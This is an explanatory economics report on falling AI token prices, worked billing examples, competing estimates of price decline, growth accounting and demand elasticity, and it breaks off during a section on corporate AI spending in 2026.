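# Falling AI token prices, business adoption and the productivity J-curve

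## Tokens, general-purpose technologies and how productivity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to a request. Companies charge for much of it by the amount used, and since 2021 the price of a given level of performance has fallen many-fold a year. About a quarter of US businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures. Economists disagree about how this has affected national productivity, which is how much an economy produces from its labour and capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence up to about June 2026 and judged the aggregate effect small so far. They trace most of the recent pickup in US productivity growth to causes older than generative AI, but think large and lasting gains are likely, with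 considerable uncertainty about size and timing.

The leading explanation for this gap is the productivity J-curve. A far-reaching new technology first requires heavy spending on reorganisation and training, which statisticians mostly do not count as investment, so measured productivity dips before it rises. If this explanation is right, weak figures today are not evidence for or against large productivity gains later.

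### What a token is and what it costs

A token is the unit of text that AI models process and sellers charge for. It can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Models split text differently, so the same paragraph can come to more tokens with one model than with another, and prices per million tokens are not quite comparable between sellers.

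Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and its sellers meter four kinds of token. The rates differ largely because the computing work differs, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Input tokens are the text that the customer sends, which the model can process in a single pass. Output tokens are the text that the model generates one token at a time, and they cost five times as much as input tokens on the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cached tokens are input that the customer has sent before, such as a long document or standing instructions. The seller keeps a processed copy for a while and charges a small fraction of the input rate to reuse it. Reasoning tokens are the working that some models generate before they answer. They do not appear in the reply, but OpenAI bills them at the output rate, and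 a single reply can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

A small bill makes this concrete. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's strongest model on public sale, and its standard rates, in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, were $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in late November 2026. Suppose a lawyer sends it a contract of 22,500 words and asks whether the supplier may raise its prices. The model generates 3,600 tokens of reasoning and then a reply of 300 words. Leaving out the few tokens in the question itself, the bill is the count of each kind of token times its rate:

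| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (input) | 30,000 | $8 | $0.240 |
| Reasoning (output) | 3,600 | $40 | $0.144 |
| Visible reply (output) | 400 | $40 | $0.016 |
| Total | 34,000 | | $0.400 |

The words that the lawyer actually reads account for 4% of the charge.

If the lawyer asks ten such questions about the same contract within half an hour, the bill without caching is $4.00. OpenAI's list prices are $10 per million tokens to store text for thirty minutes and $0.40 per million each time it is reused. At those rates, the contract costs 30 cents for the first question and 1.2 cents for each of the nine later ones. The reasoning and replies still cost $1.60, so the total is about $2.01. Anthropic's *Pricing* has a similar example, a one-hour coding session in which reading four fifths of the input from the cache lowers the cost from 70.5 cents to 52.5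 cents.

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower price per completed task. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's smaller model, costs a quarter as much as Astra per token, so the first question would cost 10 cents if Sol used the same number of tokens. If Sol needed 34,000 output tokens instead of 4,000, the question would cost 40 cents, the same as with Astra. OpenAI advises customers to compare models on the total cost of representative tasks. The cost of a task can also vary within one model, because customers can often set how much effort it puts into reasoning. A higher setting doesn't change the rate per token but can change the number of tokens billed.

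The posted rates are list prices, and buyers often pay something else. Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait for bulk processing, and large customers can negotiate discounts. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer allows it eight hours to finish them, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists the same $8 and $40 prices as Astra, but charges for reused cached text are $0.20 per million tokens, half of OpenAI's rate. For a program that sends a long record back to the model at every step of a task, that gap may matter more than the headline price. The effective price is the average that buyers pay after discounts, caching and their choice of model.

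Many companies never see a token price because they buy subscriptions. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*, a ChatGPT Business seat (a licence for one user) costs $20 a month on an annual contract or $25 month by month, and a premium seat with higher limits costs $100 or $125. Each seat includes use up to a cap, and the company can buy credits for use beyond it. At list price, $20 would pay for fifty of the lawyer's questions to Astra. Subscribers pay nothing extra per question until they reach the cap, so a fall in token prices reaches them, if at all, as a higher cap or a better model for the same fee.

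Large customers, by contrast, are moving to usage-based billing. Under new contracts for Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the seat fee covers only access, and the company bills all token usage separately at its standard rates, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Customers on older flat-fee seats move to metered billing when they renew. OpenAI also has token-based agreements for enterprise customers. Changes in token prices and increases in staff usage therefore directly affect these customers' bills.

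### Who sells inference

Demirer and colleagues describe the market as a supply chain with three overlapping kinds of business. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models, and most of them also sell access directly. Inference providers own or rent the computers that run models for customers. The big ones are the cloud platforms Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq mostly run open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. Marketplaces, of which OpenRouter is the largest, give customers a single connection to hundreds of models and send each request to a provider based on price, speed or availability. OpenRouter's main source of income is a fee of about 5%.

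One model can therefore have several sellers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI also offers models through an Amazon service, where Amazon bills the customer and the price may differ from OpenAI's own. This makes spending on AI harder to trace, because a company that uses Claude through its Amazon cloud account may record only a payment to Amazon.

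Open-weight models face more price competition than closed ones. The developer of a closed model decides who may run it, and prices for such models tend to be higher and steadier. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and in 2025 more than twenty companies sold access to some of them, which pushed prices down. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, while the number of model developers rose from 43 to 85. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so these counts describe the competitive fringe better than they describe what a typical bank or hospital buys. The study also uses Microsoft Azure records, which partly corrects for this. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, both large sellers of inference.

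### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions improve one product or one industry. Economists reserve the term general-purpose technology for the few that do much more, and the usual definition goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology spreads to most industries, it keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in OpenAI's product names.)

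The last two properties reinforce each other. A better motor makes it worthwhile for others to design machines around it, and more of these machines make it worthwhile to build a better motor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that because motor builders and machine designers don't collect the gains they create for each other, both tend to invest too little and too late, even where the eventual benefit to the economy is large.

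Following an earlier analysis by Baily and co-authors (2025), Carollo and colleagues argue that AI appears to have all three properties of a general-purpose technology. Adoption is high and growing. The core models are improving quickly, and by one estimate they cite, algorithmic advances alone make the models about three times as efficient each year. Related products such as coding assistants, search tools and specialised chips are multiplying. Carollo and colleagues add that AI, unlike the electric motor, is already speeding up research itself, and they cite protein science, the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AI coding tools in building AI. Breadth of use is the weakest part of the case, which rests partly on adoption continuing to grow. By their own account, most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI has reached a quarter of businesses, so it is still some way from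 being as widespread as electricity.

### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and growth accounting

Official statisticians measure productivity in two main ways. In its methods handbook, under *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers become more skilled or employers give each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is meant to exclude the effects of that extra equipment and skill. Its growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain.

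The method comes from the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 treated output as the product of a technology term and a function of capital and labour. Differentiating with respect to time gives the growth-accounting identity:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Each share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of capital or to workers, and the two add up to one. Using them as weights assumes competitive markets, in which each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. An input's share of income then equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Where firms have market power, the weights are inaccurate, which makes the TFP estimate inaccurate too.

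In the US private nonfarm business sector, for example, capital input grew 2.7% in 2025 and labour input, which allows for skills as well as hours, grew 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Their combined growth was 1.7%, which implies a capital share of about three eighths. Capital therefore contributed roughly 1.0 percentage point to growth (0.375 × 2.7) and labour 0.7 (0.625 × 1.1). Output grew 2.6%, and subtracting 1.7 leaves 0.9. The published TFP figure is 0.8 because of rounding.

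Subtracting labour growth from both sides of the identity shows that growth in output per unit of labour equals TFP growth plus the capital share times the growth of capital per unit of labour, which economists call capital deepening. In the 2025 example, output per unit of skill-adjusted labour rose 1.5%. Capital deepening contributed about 0.6 percentage points (0.375 × 1.6) and TFP contributed the rest.

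Spending on AI can move output per hour and TFP in opposite directions. The data centres and software that companies buy for AI count as capital, so they can raise output per hour while TFP slows. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees this pattern in the 2025 figures, in which TFP growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. It attributes more of the rise in output per hour to capital spending, some of it on AI, than to efficiency. Someone who looks only at output per hour could therefore mistake an investment boom for a gain in efficiency.

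AI tokens are a service that a bank buys, like cleaning or electricity. National productivity measures use value added, which is sales minus such purchases. The bank's measured productivity therefore improves only if the tokens add more to its sales than they cost, or help it produce the same amount in fewer hours.

Official productivity statistics will miss some gains from AI, however large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government, households and most nonprofit institutions out of its headline productivity measures because statisticians estimate their output largely from what they pay their staff, which builds in little or no productivity growth. Time that AI saves in a tax office or a public school therefore cannot show up in those measures. Total factor productivity (TFP) can also overstate technology's contribution, because it includes gains from economies of scale, better management,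 and the movement of workers and capital to more productive firms.

The other limit is the definition of capital. The agency includes equipment, buildings, inventories and land, and some intangible assets, such as software, research and development, and artistic originals. It does not list staff training or redesigned ways of working. An insurer that buys a claims-handling program acquires capital in the official sense. If it then takes twenty people off their usual work for six months to rebuild the claims department around the program, statisticians count their hours as labour but record no new asset.

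## How fast AI has become cheaper

Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, even though sellers post their prices. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers hold constant. Some track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score, others build a price index like the ones statistical agencies use for computers, and a few have tried to price a completed task.

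The results also come in different units. Natural logarithms put them on one scale, and log changes add up from year to year. A price that falls 13-fold in a year falls by ln 13, or 2.56, in logs. A 40% fall multiplies the price by 0.60, which is a fall of 0.51 in logs. On this scale, the 13-fold fall is five times as fast as the 40% fall.

### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with known answers. Researchers pick a score on it and track the price of the cheapest model that could reach that score at each date. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the latest such estimate in Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). Roodman and Bye (2026) summarised the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

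The study used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. It measured price as the cost of answering a question, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive if it needed many of them. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, Emberson and Roodman used the lowest cost of reaching each score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

The cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter. After a year, it was about 8% of the original cost, a 13-fold fall. Costs fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold).

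Roodman and Bye report that in January 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of a family of models that OpenAI launched in July 2026, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. Cheaper tokens explain only part of this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists o3 at $10 per million input tokens, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* puts Luna's input price at $0.20 after a cut in late July. If token prices fell 50-fold, Luna must also have needed no more than about a fourteenth as many tokens per question as o3.

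Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology remove it.

The averages also don't show that costs can stay nearly flat for long periods. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). A company that budgeted for a steady 13-fold fall on such work could have seen little reduction in its costs for a year.

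Earlier studies that also fixed a score found both faster and slower price declines. An Epoch AI study by Cottier and colleagues, from early 2025, tracked the price per million tokens instead of the cost per question and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For instance, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53%.

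The 900-fold figure at the top of the range deserves little weight. The fastest drops came in the final year of the data, and the study expressed doubt that they would persist. Annualising a drop measured over a short period can also produce a very large rate. For example, a price that falls threefold in two months has an annualised decline of 729-fold, even if it then stays the same.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. On GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems, that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but was based on only 19 models.

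They say their figures are lower than Cottier's because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the earliest years, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. But their main sample raised the rate of decline, because it left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. With every model included, the rate was almost half as large. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

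Even the lower of these estimates is fast by historical standards. Roodman and Bye put AI's price decline at four times the pace of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity. These ratios appear to compare log rates. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 0.14 a year in logs, and AI's rate of 2.56 is 18 times that. If so, DNA sequencing became about 47% cheaper a year, computing 35% and electricity 5%.

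AI's slower rate for a two-year-old performance level, 4.7-fold a year, would still be faster than all four. But the periods differ a lot. The computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, while the detailed AI record starts in 2023, with coarser evidence back to November 2021. The units differ as well. A kilowatt-hour does the same work in any year and for any buyer, but a GPQA score is a proxy for the work companies want done, and nobody knows quite how good a proxy it is.

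### What a price index shows

A price index has to cover a whole market, including the models that few people would choose. For example, in a made-up market, only model A is on sale in the first year. A year later, A's price has fallen slightly and two new models are on sale. B is a small model as capable as A, and C is a flagship with four times A's capability.

| Model | Capability | Price per million tokens, year 1 | Price per million tokens, year 2 |
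|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 | $9 |
| B | 1 | not on sale | $1 |
| C | 4 | not on sale | $10 |

Someone who follows the cheapest model at A's level sees the price go from $10 to $1, a 90% fall, or 2.30 in logs.

A matched-model index compares only products that were on sale at both dates. Only A was, so the index falls 10%, or 0.11 in logs. B and C cannot affect it until year 3, when each will have an earlier price to compare with.

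A hedonic index also counts new products, after adjusting their prices for quality. It uses a regression to estimate how much more a better product costs at a given date. Suppose that, across the market, a model with twice the capability costs twice as much. C has four times A's capability, so its $10 is equivalent to $2.50 for a model like A. The adjusted prices in year 2 are then $9, $1 and $2.50. Their geometric average is $2.82, down 72% from $10 the year before, or a fall of 1.27 in logs.

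Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu measured capability by combining 4,605 benchmark scores, using a statistical method from educational testing that can place students who sat different exams on one scale. The regression explains the log of each price by the model's capability plus a separate effect for each month, and the month effects make up the index.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year. The hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from more capable models arriving at similar prices. An official index built by matching models would miss most of that fall.

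The hedonic index fell unevenly. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. That period ended in the month OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and cut Luna's price, so it probably excludes much of the mid-2026 drop in Epoch's figures.

In an earlier OECD index covering text, image and other models, André and colleagues (2025) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu converts this to a fall of 0.88 log points a year.

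| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Log fall a year | Same rate in plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier and colleagues) | Cheapest token price at a given score | to early 2025 | 2.20 to 6.80 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 2.56 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.61 to 2.30 | 5- to 10-fold |
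| OECD (André and colleagues) | Quality-adjusted price index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Quality-adjusted price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Zhu, matched-model | Price per token of existing models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 7% |

The difference between the cheapest model and the average one can't explain the whole gap between 13-fold and 40%. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price fell only 0.46 to 0.84 a year in logs (about 37% to 57%), depending on the level. Part of the gap also arises because Zhu's index measures the price of tokens, so it leaves out any saving from using fewer of them, which was large for Luna.

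The estimated fall in price also depends on whether models are weighted by use. Zhu's index gives an obscure listing the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, a simpler version of the hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year unweighted (1.94 in logs) and about 21-fold weighted by tokens sold (3.07 in logs). This is a small sample from one marketplace, but it suggests that buyers moved towards the models whose value improved most. The estimates near the top of the table are probably more relevant to a buyer who is willing to switch models, while the 7% estimate is closer for a company that has stayed with the model it first chose.

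### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to build a quality-adjusted price index per completed task. One version rose 0.31 a year in logs, another rose 0.79 and a third fell 0.48, and all of their intervals included zero. The token counts were weak because they came from a single round of measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options. These results are too uncertain to show whether task prices rose, fell or held steady.

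Other data point to a large fall in the cost of work that models could already do. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used costs per task measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. By that measure, a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The made-up market shows how this can happen while the same work gets cheaper. Suppose A uses 20,000 tokens on a job in year 1, which costs 20 cents. In year 2, B does the same job with the same number of tokens for 2 cents, a tenth of the price. C finishes a harder job that A could not do, but it uses 200,000 tokens and costs $2, ten times what the hardest job cost the year before.

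The extra tokens come largely from companies now training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the successful attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this makes harder tasks possible largely because models learn to use longer outputs productively, and that such tasks often need more steps anyway. The seller pays for those steps on every request, but can spread the cost of training over all its customers. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running o3 at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. They also estimate that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question.

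List prices for the best models are about the same as they were three years ago. Studies often combine input and output prices by counting three input tokens for each output token. In Cottier's data, GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 per million tokens by this measure in November 2023, and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now cost $16 at list prices. These models are far more capable than the earlier ones, so the price of a given level of capability has fallen. But a company that always buys the best model pays about as much per token as it did in 2023, and may use many more tokens.

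Du reports a similar split. Cheap models halved in price about every 1.1 years and mid-priced ones every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du grouped the models by price, so a flagship whose input price drops below $5 leaves the flagship group. This would flatten the group's trend even if flagship models were getting cheaper.

Buyers pay much more for the last few points of performance. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's main index and GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 59. Sol cost $1.04 a task, about a third as much as Fable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. On coding work, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 80 points and Luna 75, and Luna's cost per task was about 80% lower than Sol's. Companies can therefore save a lot if they can tell which of their jobs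 need the top model.

These figures leave out the cost of people's work. A reader who replied to Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of real work also covers retries, checking and a person's approval, and that this total must fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. For example, if the AI's part of a job costs 40 cents and an employee spends 15 minutes checking it at $60 an hour, the job costs $15.40. Cutting the AI's part 13-fold lowers the total to $15.03, a saving of about 2%. Much larger savings have to come from less checking or from giving AI jobs that people now do themselves.

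### Why prices have fallen

Gundlach and colleagues separated the effects of better algorithms, cheaper AI chips and thinner profit margins by comparing open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep close to running costs, with closed ones. They divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in chip prices and attributed the remainder, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. They then used the gap between closed and open-weight models to measure how far competition had squeezed profit margins. On a log scale, algorithms account for about half to two thirds of the total decline of 5- to 10-fold a year (1.10 out of 1.61 to 2.30), and chips and thinner margins account for the rest.

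"Algorithms" here covers smaller models as well as better ways of running large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Mixture-of-experts models split the network into parts and activate only a few for each token. In one design that Du describes, 37 billion of 671 billion parameters are active at a time, which cuts the computing per token about 18-fold. Serving software also lowers costs through quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check.

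Du attributes even more of the fall in cost to technology and almost none to chips. Hardware accounts for -0.9% of the fall, and the residual, which is everything the measured inputs do not explain, accounts for 103.7%. But Du worked mainly from prices, so the residual would also include thinner profit margins and any selling below cost. Gundlach's estimate is more useful because Gundlach at least tries to exclude the effect of competition.

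Competition has played some part. Du dates a change in the pace of price cuts to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and the Chinese developer DeepSeek began selling a model at 14 cents per million input tokens. The statistical evidence for that exact date is weaker than it appears, because Du tested many dates on 60 price records and kept the one with the strongest result. A later case provides stronger evidence of competition's effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released a rival, R1, at 55 cents. Du concludes that much of the high price of reasoning models had reflected market power.

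OpenAI's price cut in July 2026, only three weeks after the GPT-5.6 launch, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of falling prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits better models, better systems for running them and better software for AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. OpenAI cut prices only for customers who pay by the token and left subscription prices and usage quotas unchanged.

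### Contaminated benchmarks and selling below cost

There are two objections to these estimates. The first is that prices have fallen less than the estimates imply, because models have been trained to do well on the tests. The second is that prices have fallen further than costs, because AI companies sell at a loss.

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training will score above its real ability. If this contamination raises the scores of small, cheap models, the price of a given score falls faster than the price of real capability. Epoch acknowledges the risk, according to the Chinese news report *AI智力进入大降价时代* (凤凰网, 2026). Zhu tested for contamination on nine of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way consistent with it.

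Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but the index fell more slowly. Depending on how Zhu handled measurement error, the annual fall in logs went from 0.51 to 0.34, from 0.75 to 0.35, or from 0.89 to 0.38. After the removal, only one of the three intervals excluded zero. The rate can change much more than the ranking because the index depends on how much a gain in capability is worth. In the made-up market, suppose that doubling capability raised the price by only 41%. C would still rank first, but its adjusted price would be $5 instead of $2.50, and the index would fall 64% instead of 72%.

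Contamination casts less doubt on the largest price falls. Suppose it inflated Luna's GPQA Diamond score so much that a model truly as good as o3 would cost ten times as much as Luna. The price of o3-level performance would still have fallen about 72-fold in 18 months, or 17-fold a year. Contamination could well explain part of the 13-fold average, but it would have to be extreme to explain most of it.

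Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, and guessed that counting those losses would make the curve much flatter. Selling below cost affects the trend only if the subsidy has grown as a share of costs. If sellers broke even on each request at the start of a three-year period and charged half their costs at the end, the subsidy would explain 0.23 a year of the fall in log prices, and the 13-fold annual rate would drop to about 10-fold. If they charged a tenth of their costs at the end, the underlying fall would still be about 6-fold a year.

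Gundlach's comparison is also evidence against subsidy as the main cause. At a given level of performance, prices fell only slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose sellers have less power to charge high prices or recover losses later. Some of those sellers may also be losing investors' money, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Subsidy is a more serious concern for Zhu's slower index. If prices went from covering all costs to covering half of them during the index's 18 months, that alone would account for 0.46 of the 0.51 annual fall.

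## What buyers do when tokens get cheaper

When tokens get cheaper, a company's AI bill can go up or down, depending on how many more tokens the company uses. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant e, quantity is proportional to price^(−e), so spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to price^(1 − e).

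The table shows this calculation for a 13-fold price fall, which is Roodman and Bye's estimate of the one-year decline at a fixed level of performance.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as many | down 40% |
| 1.0 | 13 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 17 times as many | up 29% |
| 1.5 | 47 times as many | 3.6 times as much |

Small differences in elasticity quickly lead to large differences in spending. If prices fell 13-fold a year for three years, spending would roughly double at an elasticity of 1.1, grow 47-fold at 1.5 and drop by almost four fifths at 0.8.

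The Jevons paradox also depends on whether the elasticity is above one. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. In AI, computing power takes the place of coal. If tokens become 13 times cheaper because each one takes a thirteenth of the computing, total computing changes by the same factor as spending, so it grows only if the elasticity is above one. Token use rises at any elasticity above zero, so its growth does not prove the paradox, though people often cite it as proof.

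### What usage records from 2025 show

Demirer and colleagues studied usage on OpenRouter through 2025 and by individual firms on Microsoft Azure up to June 2025. The price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter customers paid barely changed during 2025. Input tokens stayed close to $1 per million, and output tokens moved between $2 and $4. Customers were moving to better models about as fast as prices fell. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on Artificial Analysis's index, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44.

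Few customers used the best models, though. In December, about nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers used the most capable models on average, while people translating text used the weakest and paid 17 cents per million input tokens.

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but most buyers still chose closed ones. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The study's introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, but its weekly data contradict this.) Buyers who chose closed models probably value qualities the test scores don't measure, such as reliability, privacy or customer support.

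The simplest way to estimate the elasticity is to compare how much people use models with different prices. This understates the effect of price, because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. Demirer and colleagues got 0.55 with this method.

They then compared companies that sell the same open-weight model. If two providers run the same model and one cuts its price, the quality of the model can't explain the change in that provider's sales. The regression used 32,539 observations, each recording one provider's sales of one model on one day. It controlled for daily changes in demand for each model, each provider's lasting advantage or disadvantage in selling each model, and the provider's speed, delay and the length of text it accepts. The remaining variation comes from providers changing their prices relative to their rivals. The estimated elasticity was 1.11, with a standard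 error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Spending after a 13-fold price fall could therefore be anywhere from about half to almost four times its old level.

The estimate is also a poor guide to the whole market because much of the response it measures is switching between providers. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day and one cuts its price by 10%. Its sales rise by 11 million, an elasticity of about 1.1, but 9 million of those tokens come from its rival and 2 million are new. If both providers cut their prices by 10%, total sales rise from 200 million to about 204 million, an elasticity of about 0.2. OpenRouter's routing software adds to the switching by automatically sending some requests to cheaper providers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is well below 1.1 and that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short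 run.

The long-run elasticity may be higher. Firms' products and budgets are already fixed when a price cut arrives, but over a year or two firms can build new products around cheap tokens. Firms are also slow to change models. On Azure, more than half of them used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues point out that the huge growth in token use is consistent with a strong long-run response to price. Better models and growing familiarity with AI would also increase token use, so the growth alone doesn't show that the long-run response is strong.

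New model launches give some further evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. But when Google launched the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, total use grew with it. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, also cheap, took a large share within a week without visibly reducing the use of other leading models. This suggests that low prices lead buyers to use AI for work they weren't using it for before. Grok's launch was unusual, however, because a popular coding app offered the model free.

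The 2026 version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract still includes the thousandfold price fall and the 90% discount but no elasticity estimate. Demirer and colleagues had already called the earlier estimates preliminary.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used more detailed OpenRouter data, with request-level records covering over 100 trillion tokens. They compared usage with effective cost, which accounts for savings from caching, and concluded that demand is inelastic overall, with an elasticity below one. This comparison is weak evidence of how buyers respond to price, because it has the same flaw as the one that gave 0.55. The two studies agree about the short run, but only Demirer and colleagues tried to separate price from quality.

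OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) uses a licensed OpenRouter dataset of 380 trillion tokens and more than 400 models, and estimates that it covers about 2% of the world's monthly token use. OpenRouter's customers, mostly software developers, are probably quicker to switch than a typical company.

### From heavy spending to cost control

The most detailed record for 2026 comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses. These businesses' average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). "Tokenmaxxing" meant encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, and some large companies ranked employees by token use. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Its chief operating officer then said it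 was hard to connect the rising spending with benefits to customers.

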